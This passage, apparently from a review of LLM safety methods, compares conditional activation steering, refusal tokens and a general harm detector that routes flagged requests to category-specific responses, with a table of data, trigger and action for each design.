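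The slowest step is an automatic search for the layer and threshold at which each condition works best. Lee and colleagues report that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

A later test by Siu and colleagues partly supports the conditional approach. They compared it with steering every prompt, both with and without their filter for disruptive vectors. Conditional steering was generally the most effective of the three against hallucination, and its side effects were only slightly larger than those of steering every prompt with the filter. In Gemma 2 2B, one conditional method cut hallucinations by 54.5% on questions whose source text contradicted itself. But conditional steering failed against bias, where the trigger fired too often. This suggests that a specific trigger works only for harms that the model represents differently from ordinary requests.

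*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) builds the trigger for refusal into the model's own output. During training, each refusal begins with a special token for its category, and each ordinary answer begins with a token for responding. The model learns to assign a probability to each kind of refusal before it writes anything else, and the operator can adjust these probabilities separately without retraining. For example, a security company could make the hacking token less likely and leave the self-harm token unchanged.

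This makes the data and the trigger specific, while the action is still a refusal. The method requires training examples with category labels, whereas conditional steering works on a finished model. The categories are fixed once training ends, so adding a new harm would require new examples and another training run.

### A general detector with specific responses

The reverse design detects harm in general and then chooses a response to suit the category. It fits cases where refusal is the wrong response, such as Egal and Taskin's example of a child who mentions abuse at home. It also fits Ghosh and colleagues' category-wise steering, which needs a way to determine when to steer and which vector to use.

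The table compares the designs. A general detector with category vectors is the only one without a test of the whole system.

| Design | Data | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering with one condition per harm | Specific for the conditions, general for refusal | Specific | General refusal |
| Conditional steering with pooled harms | General | General | General refusal |
| Refusal tokens | Specific | Specific | Refusal, with a label for the category |
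| Choosing a category at each step of image generation | Specific | None, since it always acts | Specific |
| General detector, then a category vector | General for the detector, specific for the vectors | General | Specific |

Two-stage classifiers for weapons similarly run a broad check that takes little compute before a more careful one. Their second stage determines whether to act, while the second stage in the last row of the table determines how to act.

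The closest evidence for the last design comes from image generation, where choosing a vector for each prompt from the benchmark's own labels worked better than using one global vector. But the training data had no self-harm category, so the researchers used the violence vector for the benchmark's self-harm prompts. A deployed system would have the same problem with any harm missing from its list.

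A general refusal can serve as the fallback for harmful requests that the system can't classify. When the detector flags a request and the router is confident of its category, the system gives the response designed for that category, which improves its handling of familiar harms. If no category fits, the system refuses, which doesn't require knowing the type of harm. The detector still has to recognize unfamiliar harms for this fallback to work.
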